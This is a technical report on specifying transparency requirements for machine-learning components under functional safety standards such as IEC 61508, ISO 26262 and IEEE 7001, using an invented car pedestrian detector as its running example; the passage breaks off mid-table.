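# Specifying transparency requirements for machine learning components in safety standards

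## Safety standards, learned components and the meaning of transparency

Functional safety deals with equipment that must work correctly to protect people from harm, such as the emergency stop on a press or the brakes of a car. Functional safety standards specify how manufacturers develop, test and document that equipment. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems across industries. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), adapts it to road vehicles. Both standards date from a time when engineers wrote the rules in safety software by hand.

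Manufacturers now also want to use components that learn their behaviour from data, and the older standards offer them little help. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, mature functional safety standards do not yet deal with AI, and some forbid it. One way to fill the gap is a transparency requirement, a clause that obliges a manufacturer to make information about such a component available so that people who did not build it can judge whether it is safe enough.

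This report uses one imaginary car as an example throughout. The car has a forward-facing camera and a pedestrian detector, a neural network trained on labelled road images that marks the people in each picture. The braking controller, an ordinary hand-written program, uses those marks to estimate the time to collision and applies the brakes if the driver has not reacted. This function is called automatic emergency braking. All figures for the car are invented.

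### From a hazard to a test

Work under a functional safety standard starts with hazard analysis. IEC 61508 defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", and engineers list the hazards of their equipment before they design ways to control them. Emergency braking has at least two hazards. The car may fail to brake for a person in its path, or it may brake hard when the road ahead is clear and be hit from behind.

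For each hazardous event, the engineers then define a safety function, which is whatever must happen for the equipment to reach or stay in a safe state. Under ISO 26262, they first write a safety goal, such as "brake in time for a pedestrian in the car's path", and derive the detailed requirements from it.

A safety integrity level grades how much risk a function has to remove, and so how strict its development must be. IEC 61508 has four levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. ISO 26262 has its own scale, ASIL A to ASIL D, with D the strictest. Engineers work out the ASIL from how bad the injury could be, how often the situation comes up and whether anyone could still avoid the accident. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) explain in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that a safety goal takes the level of its hazard, and every requirement derived from the goal inherits that level. For an ASIL C item, the only software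 error-handling mechanism that the standard recommends most strongly is graceful degradation, meaning a fall-back to reduced service. For ASIL D, it also gives its strongest recommendation to independent parallel redundancy, where a second channel does the same job separately.

For hardware, the level governs working methods and also sets a maximum failure rate. A SIL 4 function in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. Engineers can estimate such rates because hardware wears out and breaks at random. Software fails because somebody made a mistake. IEC 61508 calls this a systematic failure, one that follows deterministically from a cause and disappears only when someone changes the design or the process behind it. Nobody can count the mistakes still hidden in a program, so the standards instead control how people write and check it, and require a written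 record of each step.

Those steps make up the V model. The team works down the left side of the V by turning safety requirements into an architecture, which divides the software into components and states how they interact, and then designing and coding each unit, the smallest piece that can be developed and tested separately. The team works up the right side by testing the units, then the assembled software, then the whole against the safety requirements. This division into parts, or decomposition, itself matters for safety. Salay and colleagues point out that it lets a human assessor understand a complex system, and lets analysts prove properties of the parts and combine the proofs.

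The braking controller fits this scheme well. Suppose one requirement is to apply full braking when the estimated time to collision drops below 1.2 seconds (an invented figure). One unit makes that comparison, and its tests use inputs of 1.1 and 1.3 seconds. The controller has what engineers call traceability, meaning that an assessor can follow written links from the number 1.2 in the code back to the requirement, safety goal and hazard that explain it, or from the hazard forward to the test.

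The standards also require an independent assessment, in which someone outside the development team examines the records and judges whether the work achieved functional safety. The required independence increases with the safety integrity level (SIL). Under IEC 61508, another person may be enough at SIL 1, whereas SIL 4 calls for a separate organisation. These rules rarely needed a separate clause on transparency, because the assessor could use the same documents that helped the engineers avoid mistakes to understand why the software did what it did.

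### What training produces

ISO/IEC's draft specification *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025) defines machine learning as optimising a model's parameters by computation so that the model's behaviour reflects data or experience. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted in this way rather than from rules an engineer wrote.

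For the pedestrian detector, engineers choose an architecture, here a neural network: a long chain of simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers. The parameters are the numbers in that arithmetic, often millions of them, and at the start they are close to random. The training data are road images in which people have marked every pedestrian. The loss function is a formula that scores how far the network's output lies from those marks. If f(x; θ) stands for the output for image x with parameters θ, and y for the correct answer, training searches for values of θ that make the average loss small over all N training images:

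(1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

An untrained network might give "person" a score of 0.2 for an image patch that contains a person. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the score for the right answer, in this case 1.61. The training program calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss, then makes all the changes at once. If the score rises to 0.3, the loss falls to 1.20. The program goes through the whole collection of images this way many times.

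This procedure does not assign tasks to parts of the network. The network uses the same parameters to process every image, so an adjustment that improves the result for a cyclist at dusk also slightly changes the result for a child in daylight. Such a component is non-decomposable, meaning that nobody can assign its behaviours to separate internal parts. As a result, nobody can specify or verify one part alone.

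Salay and colleagues accept that researchers may sometimes find parts inside a trained network that seem to have distinct functions, but argue that this would not help much. Such structure emerges during training and can change arbitrarily when the network is retrained on slightly different images. Even retraining on the same images may produce different parameters, with a very different structure but similar behaviour. Their argument mainly concerns networks that drive a car end to end, from camera to steering command, but they extend it to single components that are too complex. It is based on how training works, not on measurements of particular networks, so better methods of analysis could weaken it. The difficulty is already serious for an assessor, though, who can rely on a unit in ordinary software staying where its designer put it until somebody edits the code.

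"Learned" and "non-decomposable" are therefore different properties. For example, a braking-distance formula with three fitted coefficients is a learned component, but an engineer can read it in a minute. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 distinguishes parameters that engineers set by hand, parameters that an algorithm derives from data and engineers can then analyse and verify, and parameters too complex for anyone to understand, which it associates with neural networks in particular. It bases its classification of AI technologies partly on this distinction, and the classification matters for deciding which software clauses still apply.

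A system can still be decomposable when one of its components is not. The detector is one component of the car's architecture, with a defined input and output, and the hand-written controller is another. Salay and colleagues recommend that ISO 26262 discourage end-to-end learning because it leaves no stable hierarchy of components to assess.

### The parts that remain ordinary software

The detector's parameters are only numbers in a file. To use them, the car needs a program to carry out the layers' arithmetic, libraries for operations such as matrix multiplication, a compiler to translate both into machine code, and a processor. People write or design all of these in the usual way. For example, a matrix multiplication has a correct answer, which an engineer can specify in one line and test.

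For this reason, the Bureau of Indian Standards edition treats a learned component as a stack of elements. Existing principles can cover the executable code, the compilers and the hardware, and IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general standard, can be used to systematically review the C++ libraries that a network runs on. The information about pedestrians is in the parameters. Without them, a model contains very little information about the application, and its role resembles that of a library or compiler in conventional software.

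The line also helps to sort faults. Salay and colleagues class a random change to a network connection while the car is driving as a conventional fault in the software that runs the network, even though it looks specific to neural networks. Errors in the training images or in the choice of learning algorithm are specific to machine learning. A drafter can use the same line to limit the scope of a special clause. For example, there is no good reason to exempt image-scaling code from ordinary review because a network comes after it. A clean review of the code does not show whether the parameters are sound, because perfect code on a perfect processor will still run a detector that misses people in wheelchairs.

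### What "transparency" means

People use "transparency" in several incompatible ways. Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared seven standards, guidelines and laws, including the EU's AI Act, in *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency* and found no two with fully compatible conceptions of it. Nearly all treated explaining a system's outputs as part of transparency. The study was a small pilot, and its ratings depend on how the researchers interpreted the documents, but two of the best-known definitions in standards are enough to show the incompatibility.

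ISO/IEC 22989, the AI vocabulary that ISO/IEC (2022) published for other standards to build on, defines transparency and explainability separately. Transparency, as quoted in ISO/IEC's explainability draft, is the property of a system that "appropriate information about the system is communicated to relevant stakeholders". A note gives examples of such information, including performance, limitations, design choices, data sources and labelling protocols. Explainability, as restated in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, is the property of an AI system to express the important factors influencing its results in a way that humans can understand.

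TR 5469 restates transparency as information about "internal processes" being "made available", whereas the explainability draft refers to information about the system being "communicated". The difference could matter in a dispute. A manufacturer who archives the detector's training records and opens the archive on request has made them available, but it is debatable whether the manufacturer has communicated them.

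The other definition is in IEEE 7001, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that sets graded levels of transparency for different audiences. Under the draft wording given in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), transparency means that a stakeholder receives information from the system itself or from the people who designed it. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented at a level of abstraction and in a form meaningful to the stakeholder. Explainability is the extent to which non-experts can access the system's internal state and decision-making, which makes it the subset of transparency that a layperson can use.

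Suppose the carmaker gives a safety assessor an image highlighting the regions that most influenced one detection. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, the image contributes to explainability if the assessor can understand it. Under the IEEE definitions, it provides transparency but not explainability, because the assessor is an expert. The ISO/IEC definitions also allow a system to have much of one property and little of the other. A manufacturer who hands over every parameter discloses a great deal but explains almost nothing, because, as ISO/IEC's explainability draft notes, millions of parameters do not usually represent a decision process intelligibly. Conversely, the Bureau of Indian Standards edition acknowledges that developers often reach a desirable level of explainability without much transparency.

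From here on, transparency and explainability have their separate ISO/IEC senses. Transparency means that appropriate information about how a system works and how it was made is available to those who need it. Explainability means that someone can express the main factors behind a result in a way people understand. The separation suits safety work because an assessor can check whether the records exist and are complete without first deciding whether anyone can explain a neural network. One clear advantage of the IEEE wording is that it explicitly requires honesty. "Appropriate information" in the ISO/IEC sense presumably excludes false records too, but a drafter may prefer to say so.

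### How it was built, how it behaves, why it gave this output

For conventional software, an assessor can answer most questions from one set of documents. The design and code show how the engineers built the program and what it will do, and after an accident an investigator can trace back through the code to find out why it acted as it did. A learned component needs different evidence for each of these three questions, so a clause that only requires it to be "transparent" lets the manufacturer choose whichever question is easiest to answer. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) makes a similar division, sorting uses of the term into those about data, systems and outputs. For safety standards, it is more convenient to group data with training method, because both are part of how the component was made.

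The history of how the detector was built includes where the images came from, whether the people labelling them counted a cyclist as a pedestrian, which loss function the engineers chose, and which training run produced the parameters in the car. The manufacturer can disclose all of this without understanding how the network works internally, and a detector with a complete history can still perform badly.

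The detector's behaviour can be observed, mostly through tests. The carmaker might report that the detector misses 0.5 per cent of pedestrians in daylight and 4 per cent at night without street lighting (both figures invented). An overall average would hide the difference. ISO/IEC's draft counts statistical properties of all a system's decisions as part of its behaviour, and it calls an explanation of how a model's predictions generally come about "global". Test results are useful without such an explanation, but they hold only for conditions like those in the tests.

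After a crash, people ask why the detector gave a particular output. The draft calls an answer to this question a "local" explanation. If the car did not brake for a man carrying a large box, an investigator cannot tell from the average miss rate whether the box, the lighting or something in the background made the difference. The investigator needs the camera images from that moment, which are gone unless the car recorded them, and a method for connecting them to the output. Such methods exist, but the Bureau of Indian Standards edition warns that a system can give information about its decision-making that is clear and coherent but inaccurate or incomplete. An explanation therefore needs separate evidence of its fidelity, the degree to which it matches what the model computed.

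## Finding the software clauses that a learned component cannot meet

Dividing ordinary software into short, readable units also makes its test results easy to interpret. In the braking controller, the unit that checks the 1.2-second limit has one branch that brakes and one that does not, and each of its two tests runs one branch. Structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run, is therefore 100 per cent. This figure is informative because the two branches correspond to the two cases in the requirement.

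*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021), a review of 217 research papers, uses a much smaller problem to show what an engineer loses when a program has no such parts. In an appendix, two imaginary programmers have to compute the sine of a number, and the output must always lie between −1 and 1. One writes the function by hand and the other trains a small neural network.

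The first programmer uses the start of the Taylor series, which approximates the sine by adding and subtracting powers of x:

sin(x) ≈ x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!

For x = 6, the program returns 7.029, but sin(6) is about −0.28. The programmer checks the calculation and finds the terms 6, −36, 64.8, −55.5 and 27.8. The result is too high because the series stops too early, and the later terms, beginning with −9.1, would have brought the total back down. Tambon and colleagues attribute the error to the size of the last term. On either explanation, the programmer can find the faulty line and repair it. Sine repeats every 2π, so the program can first subtract 2π from 6, which gives −0.28, where the short series is accurate. The programmer can also show that the original program's error is never larger than |x|¹¹/11! for any input x.

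The second programmer trains a network on examples between −4π and 4π, and the network too sometimes returns values above 1. The programmer cannot tell from its parameters which of them caused the error. The programmer could cap every output at 1, which would satisfy the requirement but not make the answer correct. To estimate the error, the programmer trains ten networks and measures how much they disagree. However, no theory gives a threshold of disagreement for rejecting an answer, and all ten networks can agree on a wrong one.

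Tambon and colleagues admit that the comparison is uneven. They exaggerate some differences and let only the first programmer know that the sine function repeats. With that knowledge, the second programmer could shift large inputs in the same way, but still could not trace the remaining errors to a line of code.

### Five obstacles to checking a trained model

Clause 9.2 of TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, lists the problems that learned models create for verification and validation. The clause is based on argument and the literature and reports no measurements of its own. The pedestrian detector can illustrate each problem.

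The detector has no specification written in advance. The training images and the loss function take its place. An assessor who asks which requirement produces a given behaviour in the braking controller can be shown a numbered sentence. If the assessor asks which requirement makes the detector recognise a person pushing a bicycle, the closest answer is the 340 training images, out of two million, that show someone doing so (invented figures). Traceability fails here because there is no individual statement to link to.

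A learned component's behaviours are also hard to separate. Engineers usually design the protections against different hazards so that they do not interfere and can be tested separately. Suppose the car sometimes brakes for life-size people on advertising posters. The carmaker adds 20,000 images of posters, labelled as containing nobody, and retrains the detector. False braking at posters falls by half, but the detector now misses 3 per cent of the people waiting at bus shelters, up from 1 per cent, because many of them stand in front of posters (all figures invented). The data added to address one hazard have weakened the protection against another, and the carmaker can find this out only by repeating tests that seem unrelated to the change.

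Structural coverage is useful for the controller but almost meaningless for the detector. One photograph of an empty street runs nearly every line of the program that does the network's arithmetic, because the program performs much the same operations whatever the picture shows. Coverage can therefore be close to 100 per cent before anyone has tested the detector on a pedestrian. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, ordinary software tests are efficient because the structure of the program partly matches the structure of the problem. Most models learned from data lack that match.

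The detector can also seem unpredictable, although its arithmetic is deterministic. As a woman crosses the road, it may mark her in one frame, miss her in the next and mark her again in the third, even if a person could hardly tell the three frames apart. An engineer who replays the second frame will get the same miss, but cannot predict from the parameters which frame will cause it.

Drift, the remaining problem, appears after release. Training images come from a particular period, and streets change. If electric scooters were rare when the carmaker collected its images, the detector may get worse every year as more people ride them, even though nobody has changed its parameters. Retraining can help, but it may disturb other behaviours, as with the posters. Updating software is also a major task in functional safety, so TR 5469 places the assessment of update procedures at the earliest stages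 of design.

### Two audits of ISO 26262

These problems explain why some clauses fail, but finding which ones fail means going through a standard clause by clause. Salay and colleagues did this for Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software. They counted 75 techniques, 34 for individual units and the rest for the architecture. They assumed that engineers would program the architecture in the usual way and use machine learning only inside units. They sorted the 34 unit-level techniques by whether a developer could still use them.

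Some techniques work without modification, mostly because they treat the unit as a black box. A tester can try inputs at the boundary of the permitted range without knowing what is inside. Fault injection also works, since an engineer can break connections in a network or change its weights at random and observe the effect. Other techniques need adapting. In a walk-through, for example, colleagues go through the code together, which they cannot do directly with a neural network. Some techniques make no sense for a learned component. ISO 26262 discourages using one variable name for several purposes, but a trained model has no variable names in that sense.

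About 40 per cent of the 34 unit-level techniques fell into this last group. That is 13 or 14 techniques, less than a fifth of the 75 in Part 6. Across all ten parts of ISO 26262, the researchers found that machine learning affects clauses only in Part 6 and in the hazard analysis of Part 3. They also found that the strongly recommended techniques that carry over unchanged belong mostly to the lower integrity levels, so the existing clauses help least where the risk is greatest.

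Salay and colleagues suggest wording such clauses by their purpose. The rule on variable names is meant to make code clearer, so the standard could instead require "accepted clarity increasing" techniques and let developers choose suitable ones. This would remove the bias towards languages such as C, but the drafter would still have to decide what makes a component with ten million parameters clearer.

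In a longer report, Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, went through every requirement of Part 6. They counted 83 methods. The difference of eight matches the eight coding guidelines in their list, which the earlier paper apparently left out. They also separated two reasons why a method might fail: the component has no complete specification, or people cannot interpret it. For each reason they calculated how much of the standard's verification and testing would remain. The score for integrity level a is

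S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

The sums run over all methods m of one type. C(m) is 1 if a developer can still use the method and 0 otherwise. R(m, a) is 2 if ISO 26262 highly recommends the method at that level and 1 if it merely recommends it. Suppose a level had three methods with weights 2, 2 and 1, and only one of the heavier two survived. The score would be 2/5, or 0.4. Averaged over the four levels, the real scores are:

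| Situation | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification exists, but people cannot interpret the component | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Verification here means checking a piece of work against the specification from the previous step, often by reading it, whereas testing means running it. An unreadable component therefore rules out about three-quarters of verification but hardly affects testing.

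The pedestrian detector has both problems, an incomplete specification and a network that nobody can read. Salay and Czarnecki did not score this combination, but a method that is unusable with one problem is also unusable with both, so the detector can score at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. The scores depend on the researchers' judgement of each method and on the decision to count a strong recommendation double, so small differences mean little, but the drop from 0.97 to 0.26 is large enough to take seriously. The scores also give a drafter a reason to work on the specification first, because a full specification would make nearly all the testing methods usable again, even if nobody learned to read the network.

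Salay and Czarnecki accept that a full specification may be impossible and rewrite the clauses to allow for this. Part 6 requires each unit's behaviour and internal design to be described in enough detail to implement the unit. For a learned component, they would accept the strongest partial statement of behaviour the developer can write and a specification of the training, validation and test data. They add a check that the two together adequately cover the range of possible inputs.

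They also propose that developers must use ordinary programming whenever it can acceptably meet a safety requirement. The special clauses would apply only when it cannot. By their reasoning, engineers can fully specify "detect obstacles within 10 meters" and program it with sensors such as radar, but they cannot fully specify the detection of pedestrians. A car that only has to avoid pedestrians could avoid all obstacles instead, since every pedestrian is an obstacle. In some systems this would make the learned component unnecessary. In emergency braking, however, a car that brakes hard for every empty cardboard box is more likely to be hit from behind.

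Both audits deal with the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, so anyone working from a later edition should check the individual clauses again.

### The same exercise for IEC 61508-3

Annex A of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition goes through the techniques in IEC 61508-3 in 19 tables. Most rows have the same entry, that the technique is applicable to AI as well. This looks surprisingly optimistic next to the 40 per cent figure from Salay and colleagues because a note limits the annex to elements that existing standards can already handle, chiefly the libraries and other code around the trained parameters. Entries about the model itself are usually much less positive.

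One row deals with traceability from the system's safety requirements to those of the software. For general-purpose elements such as libraries, traceability works as before. It is difficult for the model, and the annex gives pedestrian detection as an example. A safety goal may be to detect all pedestrians, but nobody can define every case, such as a person in a wheelchair. The row also includes a partial answer from existing standards for industrial safety sensors. Some of these define person detection through a certain number of pixels or measurement samples, which must return a value within a stated tolerance. Developers can trace such a requirement whatever detection technology they use. A carmaker could similarly require the detector to mark anyone at least 60 pixels tall in the image (an invented figure). This would specify when the detector must mark a person, but the carmaker would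 still have to define who counts as a person.

The row on coding standards covers rules such as limited use of recursion and no automatic conversion between data types. Developers can follow these rules in the libraries, but the annex describes them as very difficult to apply to models. A file of parameters, for example, contains no recursion.

IEC 61508-3 includes 100 per cent statement coverage and 100 per cent branch coverage among its measures for structural testing. According to the annex, developers can apply these measures to the libraries and to the code that describes the model, although adequate coverage of the possible inputs may be hard to achieve. An assessor can therefore accept a coverage report for the detector's program, provided it is not also used as evidence that the detector finds pedestrians.

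In the row on module size, the annex suggests limiting the number of parameters, nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code. Such a limit is easy to check, but it does not serve the clause's original purpose. Ordinary software has a size limit because a reader can keep only so much code in mind, and a network with 10,000 parameters is not readable just because it is small.

Stateless design, in which a program keeps nothing from one cycle to the next, is the only technique the annex rejects outright. The annex gives no reason. The rejection is odd, because a detector that examines each camera frame separately also keeps nothing between frames.

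The audits suggest sorting the clauses of any software standard by what a person has to do to comply with them. A clause that requires a tester to run the component and compare its outputs with the right answers can stay, provided the specification is complete enough to determine those answers. A clause that requires a reviewer to examine source code can stay for the program that runs the model, with a note that it does not cover the model's parameters. The standard needs a substitute for any clause that requires someone to trace a behaviour to the part responsible, or to judge that part by reading it, because a learned component such as the detector cannot comply with such a clause.

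### Technology classes and usage levels

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition also sorts AI technology into three classes by how far existing standards can cover it. Developers can build and review class I technology entirely under existing functional safety standards. For class II, these standards are not sufficient, but additional methods can achieve the necessary risk reduction. For class III, no adequate methods are known.

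A learned component can be in class I. The braking-distance formula with three fitted coefficients would probably qualify, because engineers can analyse and verify the coefficients after fitting. In theory, a neural network would also qualify if someone had completely explained its behaviour.

The scheme combines the class with a usage level, which describes the technology's role. The right-hand column gives examples for the imaginary car.

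| Usage level | Role of the AI technology | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system and can make automated decisions | The pedestrian detector |
| A2 | Works inside a safety-related system but cannot make automated decisions | A network that reports a dirty camera lens for diagnosis |
| B1 | Helps to develop a safety-related function that can make automated decisions | A tool that generates code for the braking controller |
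| B2 | Helps to develop a safety-related function that cannot make automated decisions | A tool that generates code for the dirty-lens report |
| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Cruise control that changes how often emergency braking is needed |
| D | Lies outside the safety function, with enough separation to have no effect on it | A voice assistant on a separate processor |

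At level D, existing concepts of risk reduction are enough for every class of technology. From A1 to C, class II technology needs additional requirements, and the scheme offers no solution for class III. These levels also allow learning only during development, so the detector may not keep adjusting its parameters while the car is on the road.

The detector is level A1 and class II. An example in Annex B gives the same rating to a very similar deep network for a car's camera. Class II applies because methods exist to address seven desirable properties, including robustness to small changes in the image and the ability to handle cases between the training examples. The analysis that follows covers only one of the seven, the specification of the data and their labels. Its suggestions include having two people label each image and a third check a random 10 per cent.

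That is sensible practice, but it does not establish that the remaining risk is low enough for emergency braking. The boundary between classes II and III depends on whether the methods are good enough, and the scheme sets no threshold for that. Manufacturers have an interest in choosing class II, so a standard that adopts the scheme should require them to record the reasons for each classification. The record should treat each element separately, because the detector's C++ libraries can be in class I while its trained parameters are in class II.

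### Two standards still in preparation

So far this scheme is only an example in a technical report. It would gain more force from ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on the same subject, and from the third edition of IEC 61508. As of early October 2026, the catalogues of standards bodies list neither TS 22440 nor the new IEC 61508-3 as published.

DPS's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, an entry in the Albanian national catalogue, lists the new software part as a final text that has been at the formal approval stage since 1 June 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN IEC 61508-3:2025* (2025) gives a publication date of 14 September 2026 but still marks the document as unpublished, so the date was probably a plan. Voting on the hardware part closes on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3*. TS 22440 seems to be further behind. ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, an entry in the Serbian catalogue,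 lists the third part, on examples of application, as a committee draft whose comment period ended on 11 April 2026.

The main change is in the scope of the general part, IEC 61508-1. In the draft at BSI, the British standards body, the standard applies directly to class I software, but to class II software only in combination with the additional requirements of TS 22440. The same clause gives no such route for class III software, although safety integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs it. TS 22440 would go further than TR 5469, which describes methods without requiring them. The German project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, describes Part 1 of TS 22440 as a set of requirements for use with functional safety standards.

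Two smaller changes to IEC 61508-3 matter for learned components. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, the new edition moves the traceability requirements from the separate development phases into one table for the whole software life cycle, so a drafter who needs an exception for trained parameters would have fewer places to amend. The edition also adds requirements on regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change. The carmaker would discover the problem at the bus shelters through these repeated tests.

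Road vehicles come under ISO 26262 and have had a separate AI specification, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, since December 2024, so none of this directly governs the imaginary car. It matters more for industrial equipment such as warehouse robots. Until the final texts appear, a drafter in that field can use TR 5469 as guidance but has to write the binding requirements themselves.

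### How far engineers can take the detector apart

The need for substitute clauses depends on the claim that a trained network is non-decomposable. Engineers can recover some structure, most effectively by giving the network a smaller job. One example in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition is a warehouse robot with an automatic protective stop. A neural network turns camera images into a depth image, which records how far away each point is. Ordinary software converts this into a three-dimensional view, checks for a safety violation and sends a stop signal to the motor if it finds one. Existing standards cover everything except the network and its output. An assessor can also check the distances in the depth image against a written tolerance, say 5 centimetres at a range of 2 metres (an invented figure). The system is then fully traceable except inside the network.

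Engineers can move that edge inwards by replacing one network with several. The carmaker could train one detector for daylight and another for night, with separate parameters. Training on new night images would then leave the daytime detector unchanged. Interference could still occur within each detector, so training on the posters could still affect detection at the bus shelters. The carmaker would also need a rule for switching between the two detectors, and somebody would have to analyse dusk as a new hazard. If the detectors share their early layers to save computing time, as is common within a network, retraining those layers can affect both.

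Some learned detectors have a readable structure from the start. Salay and Czarnecki point to the Deformable Part Model, which represents a body as a wire frame of connected parts. Developers give it an initial model and then partly train it from examples, and researchers have used it successfully to detect pedestrians. However, more powerful types of model are usually harder to interpret, so a carmaker that insists on a readable one may have to accept more missed pedestrians.

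In distillation, developers instead take a finished network and train a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate it. If the tree then replaces the network in the car, an assessor can review it like any other set of rules, provided it is small. But the Bureau of Indian Standards edition warns that decision trees in real applications quickly become too complex to understand. If the network stays in the car and the tree only describes it, the description may be wrong in the cases that matter. For example, a tree that matches the detector's output on 97 per cent of images (an invented figure) could differ on most of the images in which the detector misses someone.

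The argument that retraining can rearrange a network's internal structure also has a weakness, because the parameters in a released car do not change, at least where a standard forbids learning on the road. If researchers found a part of the detector that reliably responds to wheelchairs, the finding would hold for that version, but the carmaker would have to check it again for the next one. Rechecking is expensive, but it is a less serious problem than having no structure to find. The stronger support for non-decomposability is that behaviours share parameters, even within a single version.

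An end-to-end driving model has no separate components for lane detection or path planning, so it lacks even the outer boundaries between components. Salay and colleagues note that such a model can sometimes need exponentially more training data than a system with a programmed architecture. Suppose the carmaker built emergency braking the same way, with a single network turning camera images into brake pressure. The rule about 1.2 seconds would no longer exist anywhere in the software. If the car hit someone, an investigator could not tell whether the network had failed to recognise the person or had misjudged the distance. The carmaker could train the network to mark pedestrians as a second output, but the braking might not depend on those marks, so a correct mark would be no evidence that the car was going to stop.

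## Deciding who must be told what, and in how much detail

A drafter has to decide who the audiences are and then how much each one should be told. If the imaginary car hits someone at night, the investigator will want the camera frames from the last few seconds. The driver has no use for those frames, but before setting off she needed to know that the detector misses more people in the dark. A clause that only requires "information about the system" doesn't ensure that either of them gets what they need.

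IEEE 7001-2021 offers a method for deciding who must be told what, and in how much detail. IEEE (2022) published the standard in March 2022 and provides the text free of charge. The standard applies to any system that can make decisions itself in response to some input, whether engineers wrote its rules or trained it. IEEE says this includes safety-critical systems. A paper by Alan Winfield, who chaired the working group, and colleagues explains a June 2020 draft using shortened definitions, so a drafter who wants to cite a transparency level should copy the wording from the standard itself.

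The standard distinguishes five groups of people who need information:

- Users need to understand what the system is doing and why, so that they neither distrust it nor rely on it too much.
- The general public and bystanders have to share streets and buildings with it.
- Safety certifiers judge whether it is safe and fit for its purpose.
- Incident investigators find out why something went wrong.
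- Lawyers and expert witnesses use what the other groups have, and may also need to know how the company managed its work.

Each group has its own scale from 0, for no transparency, to 5, for the most that is achievable. The working group had to make these scales testable, but transparency is not a physical quantity like energy consumption. Each level therefore requires something to exist, such as a manual or a recording device, and an assessor only has to decide whether it demonstrably does.

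This test is practical because two assessors will usually agree on whether a car has a recorder. It is much less useful for judging quality, because a bad manual would also pass. The standard partly addresses this by recommending IEC/IEEE 82079, a separate standard on writing instructions for use.

### The levels for investigators and certifiers

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a system at level 3 also meets levels 1 and 2. Suppose the car fails to brake for the man carrying a large box.

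**Level 1** requires a device that records the surroundings before and during an accident and can play them back. A dashboard camera would probably be enough. The investigator sees the man step off the kerb but learns nothing about how the car responded internally.

**Level 2** adds a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs. It would show that the driver never touched the brake pedal and the car never applied the brakes.

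Level 3 requires the log to follow an open or industry standard and to include high-level decisions, such as whether to start emergency braking. When Winfield and colleagues wrote their paper, cars already had a logging standard, SAE J1698 for event data recorders, but robots in general did not.

**Level 4** adds the reasons for those decisions. This is technically harder because the logger needs access to internal processes that a control system does not normally expose to other software. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* illustrates the need for this level with driverless cars whose simple event recorders showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why.

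**Level 5** adds tools that help investigators visualise the log. For the car, this could be a program that replays the camera footage with the detector's marks drawn on it.

For certifiers, level 1 consists of documents that show how the manufacturer verified and validated the system, including at least a technical specification. Verification checks whether the manufacturer built the system correctly, and validation checks whether it is the right system for the job. Level 2 requires descriptions of the system and of how the manufacturer validated it, which seems to add little to level 1. Level 3 adds a simulation that serves as a high-level model of the system.

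For the higher levels, Winfield and colleagues mention source code and everything a certifier needs to repeat the manufacturer's verification and validation, such as test metrics and benchmarks. For learning systems, they add the composition and origin of the training data. They do not say which of these items belong to level 4 and which to level 5.

This order suits ordinary software better than the pedestrian detector, because a certifier gets details of the detector's training images only near the top of the scale, even though those images are the closest thing it has to a specification.

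### Specifying before building, assessing afterwards

A manufacturer can use the levels in two procedures. In a System Transparency Specification, it decides before or during design which levels a product must reach. In a System Transparency Assessment, someone checks which levels an existing product reaches. Winfield and colleagues demonstrate each procedure on a fictional product.

Their specification is for nextVac, a maker of household robot vacuum cleaners that wants to sell to hospitals and care homes. The company first visits such places and talks to staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors. It then writes the transparency specification, followed by an initial product specification. Next, it assesses the ethical risks using BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots. The company repeats the process until the design is feasible and deals with the risks.

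The specification gives a reason for each level. For users, nextVac chooses a manual (level 1) and an interactive online guide (level 2). It leaves out a function that answers "why did you just do that?" (level 3) and one that answers "what would you do if...?" (level 4), because the robot has only a few behaviours and lights and sounds are enough to indicate them. For investigators, nextVac stops at level 3 because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. Drafters could usefully justify their omissions in the same way, so that later readers can check whether the reasons still hold.

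The example transparency assessment covers RoboTED, a robot teddy bear with cameras for eyes and an internet connection to a chatbot. An earlier risk assessment had found that accidents would be almost impossible to investigate without an event log, so the assessor assumes that the maker has added one. The assessor lists evidence for each group. For example, the bear announces that it is a robot when it wakes up, which meets level 1 for the public. Its manual warns parents that a child may become addicted to the toy or trust it too much.

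The result is a profile with a separate entry for each group. Winfield and colleagues warn that saying only that a product complies with the standard would be misleading, because reaching level 1 for a single group is enough to comply. A toy maker could do that with a suitable manual.

### Levels for the imaginary car

Winfield and colleagues recommend choosing levels according to the harm a system's failure could cause. The table compares their two profiles with an invented one for the emergency braking system.

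| Group | RoboTED, as assessed | nextVac, as specified | Imaginary car, as specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
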